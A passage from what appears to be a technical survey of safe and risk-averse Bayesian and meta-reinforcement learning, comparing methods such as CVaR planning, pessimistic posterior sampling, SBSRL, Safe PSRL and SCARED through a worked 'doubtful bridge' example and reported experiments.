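| RA-BAMCP, set to 3% | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Average task, set to 20% | 4.2 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| Average task, set to 3% | 20.7 | 26.1 | 30.1 |

At the 3% level, pessimism raised the average return of the worst 60 episodes from 5.6 to 23.5 but cut expected return by about 40%, from 50.2 to 29.6. With its risk level set to 20%, the average-task planner did worse than the risk-neutral one in all three columns. A policy trained by gradient descent for about ten hours beat RA-BAMCP at the 3% level with a score of 23.9, but RA-BAMCP had a clear lead at 20%.

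These results concern slow journeys. RA-BAMCP limits only bad returns and has no separate cost signal, so a collision would count only if the designer had included a penalty for it in the reward. In the bridge example, testing a rotten bridge returns 3 whether or not the agent falls, so the CVaR of the return does not reflect the fall. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) instead maximises expected reward while holding the CVaR of a separate cost below a limit, using a multiplier that the search adjusts as it runs.

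### Taking the worst of several samples

A simple way to make posterior sampling pessimistic is to draw several tasks instead of one and plan for the worst of them. Wang and Zhou (2025) do roughly this in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. To guard against the worst tenth of the posterior, their algorithm draws ten models and values each action by the lowest of the ten predictions. The rest works as in ordinary posterior sampling, which draws only one model.

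Ordinary posterior sampling crosses the bridge with probability 0.8. An agent that draws five models crosses only if the bridge is sound in all of them, which has probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. With ten models, the probability is 0.11. The expected cost falls from 0.16 to 0.066 with five models and 0.021 with ten. The agent still never tests the bridge, because it updates its posterior only between episodes and plans as if it would learn nothing during the episode.

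In longer problems, the algorithm picks the lowest prediction separately for each state and action. A plan may therefore use one model's prediction at one step and a different model's at the next, even though the real task never changes.

Wang and Zhou prove that the gap between a policy's pessimistic value and its true value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of observations. The gap also grows with the level of caution. Guarding against the worst half of the posterior amounts to subtracting 0.80 standard deviations of the remaining uncertainty, compared with 1.75 for the worst tenth and 2.67 for the worst hundredth.

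They tested the algorithm on Frozen Lake, a small grid with slippery ice and four holes. A player who falls in loses time, and the chance of climbing out at each attempt is unknown. When that chance was 0.1, the most cautious of four settings, which guarded against the worst 1%, lost the least reward. When it was 0.6 or 0.8, guarding against the worst 20% was best. Pessimism is thus most useful where mistakes are hard to undo. It also takes more computation, about 253 seconds for the most cautious setting compared with 10 for ordinary posterior sampling.

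Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use sampled models to limit a cost that is separate from the reward. They consider one environment with unknown dynamics instead of a family of training tasks, but each sampled model can be treated as a possible task. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a set of models from a prior before learning begins, then adjusts them as data come in so that they stay within the range the data allow. In each episode, it considers only policies whose expected cost in every sampled model is within the limit, less a small safety margin, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Because SBSRL does not average costs across models, low costs in safe models cannot offset a high cost in a dangerous one.

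With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues use this to prove that, with high probability, the expected cost in the real environment stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. The cost of a single run can still exceed the limit. The proof may require a very large number of samples, and the experiments used 30. That is enough for the doubtful bridge, because the samples would almost certainly include a rotten bridge, but a task with a probability of 1 in 100 would be missing from 30 independent samples about 74% of the time.

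In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within its limit throughout training in all five runs of each task. A version that enforced the limit only in the average model exceeded it in both tasks. The team also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres, using an ensemble of neural networks instead of the original statistical model and starting from a set of recorded drives. The car stayed within the limit and improved on its initial policy. Enforcing the limit only on the average prediction led to higher costs.

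### A limit on the worst 20% at the bridge

CVaR also applies to costs, where it is the average over the fraction of cases with the highest cost. If the agent crosses the doubtful bridge without testing it, it falls in 20% of cases. These are the worst 20%, so the CVaR of cost at that level is 1. If the agent tests the bridge first, it falls in 2% of all cases, which is a tenth of the worst 20%, so the CVaR is 0.1. If it takes the detour, the CVaR is 0.

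A limit of 0.05 therefore rules out both crossing and always testing. The agent's best policy is to toss a fair coin to choose between testing and the detour. It then falls in 1% of cases, which gives a CVaR of 0.05, and its expected reward is $(7.8+4)/2=5.9$. If the policy must be deterministic, the agent has to take the detour, for a reward of 4.

For a harm that happens at most once, CVaR is the probability of harm divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1. A limit of 0.05 on the worst 20% is then the same rule as an average budget of 0.01, so using CVaR only lowers the budget. The two rules differ when harms vary in size. A 1% chance of a harm of size 10 and a 10% chance of a harm of size 1 have the same average, but over the worst 1% of cases their averages are 10 and 1.

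CVaR does make it clearer which tasks the limit protects. If costs are never negative, a limit on the worst fraction $\alpha$ keeps the expected cost within that limit in every task with probability at least $\alpha$, because the adversary could put all the weight on that task. The coin-tossing agent has an expected cost of exactly 0.05 when the bridge is rotten. A designer who worries about a task with probability 0.01 can set $\alpha$ to 0.01.

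### When pessimism forbids the test

The main objection to pessimism is that it can keep an agent from making the observation that would end it. An agent that takes the detour because the bridge might be rotten learns nothing about the bridge, so it will have the same reason to take the detour tomorrow. The result that pessimism fades with data doesn't by itself answer this objection, because Wang and Zhou assume that observations of the actions in question continue. Their experiments suggest that the problem does occur. In a test with ten options of unknown value, the most cautious setting had lost the least reward after about 50,000 rounds but the most after 200,000.

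Defenders can reply that a Bayes-adaptive planner accounts for what it will learn. If an agent plans as if its belief were fixed, testing the bridge has no benefit in its plan at any level of pessimism. An agent that optimises the CVaR of its return over information states takes into account that it will cross if the test goes well, so it tests for any $\alpha$ between 0.24 and 0.8.

The reply works only up to a point. Suppose that the agent has to cross the river ten times and that a single test establishes permanently whether the bridge is sound. Testing then returns 99 if the bridge is sound and 39 if it is rotten, while ten detours return 40. The test is now extremely valuable on average, yet the level of $\alpha$ above which the agent chooses it falls only from 0.24 to just over 0.20. At 0.20 or below, the agent never tests, however many crossings lie ahead, because the adversary can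 make it certain that the bridge is rotten, which leaves nothing to learn from a test.

Rigter and colleagues' other experiment, a betting game, has the same feature. The agent starts with 10 units and can bet up to six times on a game whose odds are unknown but probably very good. The risk-neutral planner finished with 59 units on average, and RA-BAMCP finished with 47 when set to 20%. When set to 3%, RA-BAMCP finished with 10.00, so it hardly ever placed a bet. The first bet loses with probability 1/11, and an adversary with a factor of 33 can make that loss certain. RA-BAMCP avoided betting even though a one-unit bet would have revealed a good deal about the odds and its planning accounts for such information.

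Some researchers accept this outcome. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) treats exploration as undesirable in high-risk settings and looks for the best fixed policy, which doesn't adapt. Other researchers look for information that is safe to collect. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, the agent at first avoids a move because it can see no way back. It explores in other directions, sees more of the map from a distance, and then makes the move.

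SBSRL requires this kind of search. In each episode, its policy must stay within the cost limit in every sampled model and also visit enough poorly understood situations. The second requirement changes nothing if the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, and exploration stops once no safe policy can meet it. But SBSRL must start from a policy known to be safe, and its guarantee of near-optimal reward covers only policies it can reach from there through a continuous series of safe ones. It may therefore miss a better policy that is itself safe but is separated from the starting policy by unsafe ones.

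## What the cost critic should be given: a belief, a sampled task or the whole history

Every definition of safety so far depends on predicting the harm that will follow an action, and in large problems a cost critic makes that prediction. Besides the physical state, the critic's input must include some information about the task. A belief-conditioned critic takes the agent's whole belief as input, for example as the mean and spread of a Gaussian over the latent variable. Other critics take a single task sampled from the belief, or the context itself with no explicit belief. The choice matters most early in a new task, because once the agent is sure which task it faces, a sample from its belief contains the same information as the belief.

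### Checking safety with one drawn task

The example of the doubtful bridge shows what a sampled task leaves out. In the ideal case, each value of the latent variable corresponds to exactly one task, and the critic has learned every task perfectly. If the critic receives the belief that the bridge is sound with probability 0.8, a filter with a threshold of 0.95 blocks crossing the bridge untested but allows testing it, as before.

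If the critic receives a sampled task instead, the agent draws "sound" with probability 0.8. Crossing a sound bridge has a safety value of 1, so the filter lets the agent cross. But the draw adds no evidence about the real bridge, which is still rotten with probability 0.2. The agent therefore falls with probability $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, the same as under posterior sampling without a filter. If the agent draws "rotten", the filter is too strict. It blocks the test as well as the crossing, because testing a rotten bridge has a safety value of only 0.9.

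Li and colleagues' theory defines safety over the physical state and the belief, but the critic in their algorithm, ISDAC, receives a value drawn from the belief. While it adapts, the agent draws a new value at every step and uses it for both the task actor and the filter. A draw that makes a dangerous action look attractive can therefore also make it look safe. If the filter had its own independent draw, the probability of a fall would be $0.8\times0.8\times0.2=0.128$. Redrawing at every step also increases the risk if the safety actor responds to a blocked crossing by waiting at the bridge, because the agent then crosses as soon as it draws "sound". With the shared draw, the probability of a fall rises to 0.192 after two steps and 0.198 after three. PEARL avoids this by keeping one draw for a whole episode.

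An obvious repair is to take many draws and average the critic's predictions. At the bridge the average is 0.8, and the filter blocks the crossing. In general, though, the average can overstate safety:

$$\sum_M b(M)\,\max_\pi Q_M^\pi(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\sum_M b(M)\,Q_M^\pi(s,a),$$

where $Q_M^\pi$ is the safety value in task $M$. The left side picks the best policy for each task separately, as if the agent were about to learn which task it is in. The right side has to use one policy for all of them. Suppose that one of two routes leads home, the other ends in a fatal drop, and the agent has no idea which is which. In each task some policy gets home safely, so the average over draws is 1, while the agent's real chance is 0.5.

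A related limitation of ISDAC is that its training target uses the same draw before and after the step, whereas the Bellman equation over information states updates the belief after each observation. The critic therefore has no direct way to value what the agent is about to learn.

### Training on uncertain contexts

The problem may be less severe in a trained network than in the ideal case. Each update of ISDAC's critic pairs a sample from the encoder's Gaussian with transitions from the task that produced the context. If the context contains no evidence about the bridge, the encoder outputs the same Gaussian whether the bridge is sound or rotten. The same sample is then paired with a fall in some updates and a safe crossing in others, so the critic minimizes its squared error by predicting the average cost.

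Suppose that a fraction $f$ of training contexts are uninformative and the rest identify the task. In an uninformative context the agent draws "sound" with probability 0.8, whatever the truth. The critic's value for crossing after a draw of "sound" is then

$$\frac{(1-f)\times0.8+f\times0.8\times0.8}{0.8}=1-0.2f.$$

With a threshold of 0.95, the filter blocks the crossing if more than a quarter of the training contexts are uninformative. It then blocks the crossing even after a test has proved the bridge sound, because the critic receives the same input, "sound", in both situations.

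With a continuous latent variable, the encoder could place uncertain contexts in a separate region, so a sample from that region would indicate to the critic that the task is unclear. In ISDAC, the degree of separation depends on how much evidence the training contexts contain. The penalty that pulls the encoder towards a standard Gaussian makes separation harder, because that Gaussian is wide and may overlap with the regions for known tasks.

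Sampling a task does give the critic a simpler function to learn, and an agent that commits to one sampled task for an episode explores more purposefully than one that acts at random. *FOCAL* (2020), which learns entirely from recorded data, goes further and gives each context a single representation with no uncertainty. The justification is that, under certain assumptions, a few randomly chosen transitions are enough to identify the task. The bridge example violates those assumptions because every step of the approach road looks the same whether the bridge is sound or rotten.

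FOCAL's encoder has trouble representing uncertainty about the task because of how it is trained. It is trained to put contexts from the same task close together and contexts from different tasks far apart, which leaves no natural place for a context that fits two tasks. The fixed output isn't itself the problem, since VariBAD's mean and spread are also fixed once the context is given, and they describe uncertainty well.

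### Keeping the draw and tightening the budget

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, keep posterior sampling but give it a safety margin. Their algorithm, Safe PSRL, faces one environment with known rewards and costs and unknown transition probabilities. Before episode $k$ it draws a model from the posterior and plans in that model for a budget of $d-\epsilon_k$ instead of $d$. The margin $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$. A multiplier $\lambda_k$ sets the price of cost and changes after each episode:

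$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\hat C_k+\epsilon_k-d\big),$$

where $\hat C_k$ is the expected cost of the chosen policy in the drawn model.

The margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$, a rate that comes from the proof. The real cost can exceed the cost predicted by the drawn model, but the total excess over $K$ episodes grows no faster than about $\sqrt K$, because the posterior becomes more accurate. The sum of $1/\sqrt k$ over the first $K$ episodes is about $2\sqrt K$, so the margins can offset this excess. Kalagarla and his co-authors prove that the expected total violation stays below a constant, however many episodes there are, while the total loss of reward grows like $\sqrt K$. The proof requires that every model in the prior has some policy with an expected cost of at most $c_0$, a known number below the budget. The agent doesn't need to know that policy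 in advance.

"Total violation" here is the sum of cost minus budget over all episodes, so an episode under budget offsets one over it. Ho and colleagues criticised the same kind of averaging within a single run.

In the experiment, a device streams media through a base station that offers a fast and a slow service. The device tries not to run out of data, but may use the fast service for only 5 of the 10 steps in an episode on average. With the margin from the theorem, the tightened budget would have been negative for about the first 250,000 episodes, so the experiment used only 0.05 times that margin. Over 400,000 episodes, Safe PSRL lost much less reward than DOPE, an algorithm that starts from a known safe policy and relies on it for a long time. Safe PSRL's total cost exceeded the total budget only at the start, the period that matters most for safe exploration, when $\lambda$ was still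 near zero and several policies broke the limit.

A margin also does little at the bridge, because it helps when the drawn model gets the size of a risk slightly wrong, not when the model leaves the risk out. If the agent draws "sound", the predicted cost of crossing is zero, so a higher penalty on cost doesn't change the plan. The agent crosses on its first journey with probability 0.8, as in ordinary posterior sampling. Over many journeys it is certain to cross eventually, so its overall probability of falling is 0.2. It never falls twice, because after the first fall it knows that the bridge is rotten. The total violation is therefore bounded, as the theorem guarantees, but the bound doesn't rule out the first fall.

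### Learning from the whole history

A critic that receives the full context has at least as much information as one that receives a belief, because the belief is computed from the context. It can also learn to account for uncertainty without computing a belief. In training, the same walk along the approach road leads to a sound bridge in 80% of tasks and a rotten one in 20%, so a critic that minimises squared error will predict a cost of 0.2 for crossing after that walk, just as a belief-conditioned critic would. A successful test of the bridge changes the history, so the prediction can then fall to zero. However, the network has to learn the inference from a long input, and it is hard to tell how uncertain the agent is.

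SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual), a safe in-context method by Moeini and colleagues, takes this approach. A transformer takes as input the state, action, reward and cost of up to 1,500 past steps. Separate critics learn to predict future reward and future cost from its output.

SCARED limits the expected cost of each of $K$ episodes to a budget $\delta$, for which the textbook solution is a separate multiplier for each episode. Moeini and colleagues reject this because the designer would have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and multipliers for later episodes would get fewer updates. Applying one ordinary multiplier to the sum has a different fault. With a budget of 5, two episodes with expected costs of 8 and 2 would cancel out. SCARED uses one multiplier but counts only the excess. The policy maximises

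$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K G_k\Big]-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\big[\mathbb{E}_\pi[C_k]-\delta\big]_+,\qquad\text{and then}\quad \lambda\leftarrow\Big[\lambda+\eta\max_k\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C_k]-\delta\big)\Big]_+.$$

Here $G_k$ and $C_k$ are the return and cost of episode $k$, $\eta$ is a step size, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. In the example, the penalty is $3\lambda$, and $\lambda$ rises because the worst episode exceeds the budget by 3.

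Moeini and colleagues prove that if these updates reach a fixed point, where neither the policy nor the multiplier changes, the policy solves the original problem. A positive multiplier can stay the same only if the costliest episode is exactly at the budget, and a multiplier of zero only if no episode is over it. Either way, every episode is within budget and the penalty is zero. The policy also maximises the penalised return, so no other policy within the budget can have a higher return. Conversely, every optimal policy is a fixed point for a suitable multiplier if the problem with separate multipliers has the same optimum as the constrained one. They don't prove that training reaches a fixed point, and training can enforce the budget only on the tasks it includes.

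The implementation departs slightly from the theorem by penalising the policy for predicted cost only in recorded episodes that went over budget. At the doubtful bridge, it penalises the policy for the one in five crossings that end in a fall but not for the others, although the agent takes the same risk each time.

The policy receives the remaining budget as an input, and training draws a new starting budget for each task, so a user can choose the starting budget for a new task without retraining.

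### Finding obstacles by hitting them

Some of SCARED's benchmarks vary the location of the danger between tasks, while none of ISDAC's did. In SafeDarkRoom, the agent moves on a 9 by 9 grid and knows only its own position. Reaching a hidden goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while stepping on any of 25 hidden obstacles incurs a cost of 1. The agent has 50 episodes of up to 30 steps in the same room, and it can locate an obstacle only by hitting it. There are more than $10^{20}$ possible arrangements of the obstacles, so a belief could not list a probability for each arrangement.

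SafeDarkMujoco is a continuous version with a simulated point robot or car that cannot sense obstacles from a distance. In SafeVelocity, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant have to run at a target velocity that varies between tasks. The test velocities come from the same range as the training velocities but do not appear in training.

For SafeDarkRoom and SafeDarkMujoco, Moeini and colleagues made the test harder by shifting obstacles away from the centre. The probability of an obstacle at distance $x$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-x/2}$ in training and to $e^{x/2}$ in testing. A corner of the grid is thus about 17 times less likely than the centre to hold an obstacle in training, and about 17 times more likely in testing. Goals shift outwards in the same way. Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test distributions stop overlapping as the bias grows without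 limit, but their experiments use a moderate bias, so the same layout can occur in both.

The experiments compared SCARED with three baselines. Safe algorithm distillation trains a transformer to imitate recorded learning histories of a conventional safe RL algorithm. The other two, MAML with a cost penalty and SafeMeta, update the policy's weights in each new task. SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments. Safe algorithm distillation came close to SCARED in SafeDarkRoom but adapted more slowly. In SafeDarkMujoco, safe algorithm distillation improved its return but not its cost, and on the Ant its cost rose as its return declined. MAML with a cost penalty did not adapt safely in any environment. SafeMeta earned higher returns in SafeVelocity but did not reduce its violations.

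Moeini and colleagues also ran each method with 100 different budgets, from 1 to 10 in SafeDarkRoom, 10 to 50 in SafeDarkMujoco and 0 to 5 in SafeVelocity. SCARED earned more reward as the budget grew. The cost of its worst episode followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. The baselines showed no such pattern. In SafeDarkRoom, safe algorithm distillation tended to earn less reward with a larger budget.

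The most direct evidence that history matters is an ablation in SafeDarkRoom, where SCARED did worse with a context of 150 steps than with one of 1,500. The longer context covers all 50 episodes, while the shorter one covers about the last five, so the agent loses its record of obstacles it hit earlier. Network size made little difference.

Moeini and colleagues argue that most earlier meta-RL methods generalise poorly because they match a new task to a similar training task. The test with obstacles near the edges gives this some support. An agent that learns to avoid any cell where it has incurred a cost can use that rule even in layouts unlike those in training. But the baselines differ from SCARED in their training data, objectives and networks as well as in their use of history, so we can't tell from the results how much of the advantage comes from what the critic receives.

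SCARED also uses its cost critic only to shape the policy during training, so nothing checks individual actions in a new task. The shield of Kwon and colleagues checks them with four critics, each given an encoding of the history. The table shows how adding the shield changed SCARED's results, averaged over a range of budgets.

| Environment | Change in total return | Change in average episode cost |
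|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| SafeDarkMujoco, point robot | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| SafeDarkMujoco, car | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| SafeVelocity, Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| SafeVelocity, HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

The averages don't show that, in both versions of SafeDarkMujoco, the shielded agent had higher costs than SCARED at first. It became the safer of the two only in the second episode with the car and the third with the point robot. On the HalfCheetah, the shield made the agent very cautious. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this is because their model's prediction error there was about five times as large as in any other environment.

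The shield uses the highest of the four critics' predictions. This guards against uncertainty from limited training, since the predictions tend to differ when the critics were trained on too few similar histories. It does not guard against the uncertainty about the bridge, because four well-trained critics would all predict a cost of 0.2 for crossing it, and the maximum would also be 0.2.

### Whether the encoder keeps what matters for cost

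Two warehouses might have the same layout, floor and goal, but with the forbidden area on the left in one and on the right in the other. An encoder trained without costs, like those of PEARL and VariBAD, has no training signal for distinguishing them. A critic that receives only the encoder's output would therefore assign the same intermediate risk to the left and right areas, even after the agent had entered one and incurred a cost.

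Many encoders are designed with this aim. *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) presents CORRO, an encoder meant to capture rewards and transition dynamics while ignoring the behaviour of the policy that collected the data. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for data from the same task and different outputs for data from different tasks. Ignoring the policy's behaviour is useful for safety because a cautious agent and a reckless one will gather very different contexts in the same task. When an unfamiliar policy supplied the context, returns fell for CORRO, FOCAL and an offline version of PEARL, but CORRO's stayed well above the other two. However, CORRO's design aim does not require it to separate the two warehouses.

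*Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder that, according to Moeini and colleagues, combines cost relabelling with contrastive learning to identify tasks by their safety constraints. The published code first trains a cost model and a generative model of the data for each training task, then the encoder, and finally the policy.

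This order suggests how relabelling helps. A cost model for the second warehouse can assign a cost to a step recorded in the first. This produces two examples with the same position and movement but different costs, so the encoder can distinguish them only by cost. Recorded data might contain few such pairs, especially if the policy that collected the data rarely entered a forbidden area. However, a relabelled example is only as accurate as the cost model, which must extrapolate to places that the recorded data for its own task never reached.

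The code includes FOCAL and CORRO encoders as baselines, so one can compare cost-aware encoders with ordinary ones. But most environments have only three training tasks, and one has two. An encoder could separate so few tasks without learning anything general about hazards, although the code also provides a test on unseen tasks in one environment.

Another difficulty with recorded data is that the transitions and rewards an agent encounters while adapting online can be distributed differently from those in its training data, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation*. An encoder that has learned to recognise hazards in the recorded data may then misread the agent's own experience.

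Other training methods can also make an encoder sensitive to cost. ISDAC trains its encoder partly on the errors of its safety critic, although its tests contained no differences in danger for the encoder to learn. Kwon and colleagues train their encoder to predict each step's cost and reward. FOCAL keeps the critic's errors from influencing the encoder, so adding a cost critic would not make its encoder sensitive to cost.

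### Changing only the critic's input

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the critic's input.

| Comparison | Critic's input | What else differs | Do hazards differ between tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISDAC and PEARL-Lagrangian | A draw in both | Definition of safety, filter | No |
| SCARED and safe algorithm distillation | History in SCARED, no critic in the other | Training data, objective, network size | Obstacles do |
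| SCARED with and without the shield | History in both | Filter, number of critics, training of the encoder | Obstacles do |

The simulated street crossings of Hu and colleagues come closest to comparing a belief with a sampled task. The two types of person posed different dangers, and the car that used a belief over the types was safer than the one that assumed the most likely type. But the second car didn't draw a type at random, and both cars used nearly exact solutions instead of learned critics. The result supports keeping the uncertainty, though it doesn't show whether a neural network trained on sampled tasks would lose it.

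A direct test could use a version of SafeDarkRoom with a few dozen possible layouts, so that Bayes' rule gives the exact belief. The critic would receive the belief, one draw from it or the full history, while the training data, actor and filter stayed the same. Two further critics, one with no information about the layout and one with the true layout, would show how much knowing the layout helps. The test would have to count costs from the first step, because any advantage of the belief over a draw should be largest then and shrink as the agent identifies the room. If critics trained on uncertain contexts learn to compensate, this advantage should be small from the beginning.

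## How much risk identifying the task requires

At the doubtful bridge, whether a safety limit slows the agent's identification of its task, and whether some harm is unavoidable, depends on how much expected cost the limit allows. The table gives the plan with the highest expected reward for each limit.

| Budget | Best plan | Expected reward | Probability of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detour | 4 | 0 |
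| 0.01 | Detour or test, with equal probability | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | Test | 7.8 | 1 |
| 0.11 | Test or cross untested, with equal probability | 7.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 or more | Cross untested | 8 | 0 |

When the budget is below 0.02, the agent uses any increase to replace detours with tests. A test earns 3.8 more than a detour at an expected cost of 0.02, so reward rises by $3.8/0.02=190$ per unit of cost. Between 0.02 and 0.2, the agent replaces tests with untested crossings, and reward rises by only $0.2/0.18\approx1.1$ per unit. These rates are the values of the multiplier $\lambda$ in the two ranges. The agent should test if preventing one fall is worth between 1.1 and 190 units of reward to the operator. Tightening the budget from 0.2 to 0.02 prevents nine falls in ten and reduces reward by 2.5%, while preventing the remaining falls as well reduces it by almost half.

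The last column shows that a moderate risk limit makes the agent investigate more than it would with no limit. With a budget of 0.02, the agent must test the bridge before crossing it, but with a budget of zero it can't run the test, because the test itself carries some risk. An agent that crosses without testing also learns whether the bridge is sound, but it falls if the bridge is rotten.

### When some harm is unavoidable

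The detour guarantees that the agent at the bridge can stay safe. Suppose instead that there are two possible tasks, A and B, and that every available first action, including waiting, is certain to cause harm in at least one of them. Whatever action $a$ the agent takes, the probability of harm is then

$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid a)=\sum_{M}b(M)\,\mathbf 1\{a\text{ is harmful in }M\}\;\ge\;\min\big(b(A),b(B)\big),$$

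because the sum includes at least one of the two tasks. Randomising doesn't help, since an average of numbers that are all at least this large is at least this large too. Nor does better inference, because the agent has no new evidence before its first action. If a harmful action causes harm only with probability $h$, the bound is $h$ times as large.

The result is worse if the designer wants to limit the probability of harm in each task separately. Every action is harmful in A, in B or in both, so under any policy the probabilities of harm in the two tasks add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be one half or more.

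A harmless action removes this limit only if it helps the agent identify the task. If its outcome is the same in both tasks, the limit still applies when the agent first tries something else. To identify the task without risk, the agent needs an action that is safe in every task it considers possible and whose outcome differs between them.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove a version of this for learning over many rounds. In their example, an action is a vector $a$, and it is safe if $f\cdot a\le0$ for some unknown $f$. If zero is the only action the learner knows to be safe, playing it reveals nothing about $f$, because $f\cdot0=0$ for every $f$. More generally, suppose the learner knows the effects of its safe actions exactly and still can't show that any other action is safe. If the best action it knows to be safe is worse than the best truly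 safe one by $c^*$, then a learner that must stay safe in every round loses at least $c^*$ per round forever. Most of the difficulty disappears if the limit applies only to the sum of violations over all rounds, because the learner can then try actions that might be safe but haven't been shown to be.

Sridharan and Yoo also give conditions under which safe learning works. With finitely many actions, it works if any two remaining hypotheses about the constraint differ by at least a minimum amount on some action in the initial safe set. With linear constraints, the learner can try a scaled-down version of an action first. Similarly, a delivery robot might brake gently to learn how much grip a wet floor offers, and so predict what hard braking would do. This works only if gentle and hard braking are related in the way the robot assumes.

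### Free and costly evidence

Identifying the task adds no risk if the agent can do it from the rewards or movements it observes while behaving safely. Suppose a sign by the bridge is right about the bridge's condition 90% of the time and reading it has no cost. An agent that crosses if the sign reads "sound" and otherwise takes the detour has an expected reward of $0.72\times10+0.26\times4=8.24$. It falls only if the bridge is rotten and the sign is wrong, so its expected cost is $0.2\times0.1=0.02$. Its expected reward is higher than if it crossed without testing the bridge, and its expected cost is the same as with the test.

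Evidence is costly if the agent can get it only by risking harm, as with the obstacles in SafeDarkRoom that an agent finds by hitting them. In Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, the learner has a set of machines, and machine $i$ causes damage with an unknown probability $\mu_i$ each time it is used. The simplest rule is to stop using a machine after it first causes damage. Each dangerous machine then causes damage at most once, and the learner never discards a perfectly safe one. The expected number of uses of dangerous machines is at most

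$$\sum_{i:\,\mu_i>0}\frac1{\mu_i}.$$

A machine that causes damage one time in a hundred therefore gets at most 100 uses on average. The total harm is limited however long the learner continues, which is reassuring for scratches but not for deaths. Castellano and colleagues accept that a learner with no prior model can't avoid all unsafe events. If some damage is tolerable, a single event doesn't prove a machine unsafe, so the learner needs a statistical test, which may also discard some safe machines.

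An agent can also get information without a dangerous experiment by asking a person, such as a local resident who knows the condition of the bridge. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can consult a mentor. It proves that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, the rate of questions can fall towards zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to MDPs in which some mistakes are permanent, provided that the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

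### Does safety slow learning?

Theoretical results on this question appear to conflict, partly because they make different assumptions about what the learner knows at the start. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies a single environment with known costs and unknown transition probabilities. Its algorithm, SWEET, starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin. It follows slightly randomised versions of this policy until its model predicts the policy's cost accurately. Then, among all policies whose predicted cost plus the largest plausible error is within the limit, it explores with the one it is most uncertain about. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and SWEET needs as many episodes as unconstrained methods, up to a constant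 factor. Huang and colleagues note that zero violation would be impossible without prior information.

Research on finding the best of several options does report that safety constraints increase the number of trials needed. The lower bound on trials in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) has an extra term for finding the boundary between safe and unsafe values. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) also finds an extra term for its algorithm, because the constraint forces the algorithm to begin with a phase of safe exploration.

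A guarantee may also cover only the policy that the learner finally returns. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give an algorithm for problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. If the final policy may exceed its budget by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same as for learning with no constraint. If the final policy must not exceed its budget at all, it needs about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the gap between the budget and the cost of the safest policy. With ten steps and a gap of 1, that is 100 times as many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, had shown that the strict version is inherently harder than unconstrained learning,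 and gets harder as the gap shrinks. Neither of Liu and colleagues' figures is for safe exploration, because their algorithm deliberately underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions while it learns, which encourages it to try them.

In *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020) require safety in every round but let the learner randomize its choice of action. The expected reward of that choice, given what the learner knows, must be at least 0, the reward of a safe option. The learner can therefore explore an option with an expected reward of −1 by picking it with probability 2/3 and an option with an expected reward of 2 with probability 1/3. A rule that forbade every option with a negative expected reward would prevent the learner from ever exploring such an option. The order of exploration matters, because if the learner first tries its promising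 options by themselves and they all turn out badly, it has nothing left to offset the risk of trying the others.

### A safe policy from training

In meta-RL, training on other tasks can supply the safe starting policy that these methods need. Ni and Kamgarpour require every policy the agent tries in a new task to have an expected cost within the limit in that task. As in SBSRL, safety in one possible task therefore can't offset harm in another.

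Training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no damage. The algorithm samples tasks and keeps a smaller set that covers the family, so a new task is very likely to be close to one in the set. For each task in the set, the algorithm learns a near-optimal policy and records its expected reward and cost. It also learns one policy, $\pi_s$, that is feasible in every task in the set.

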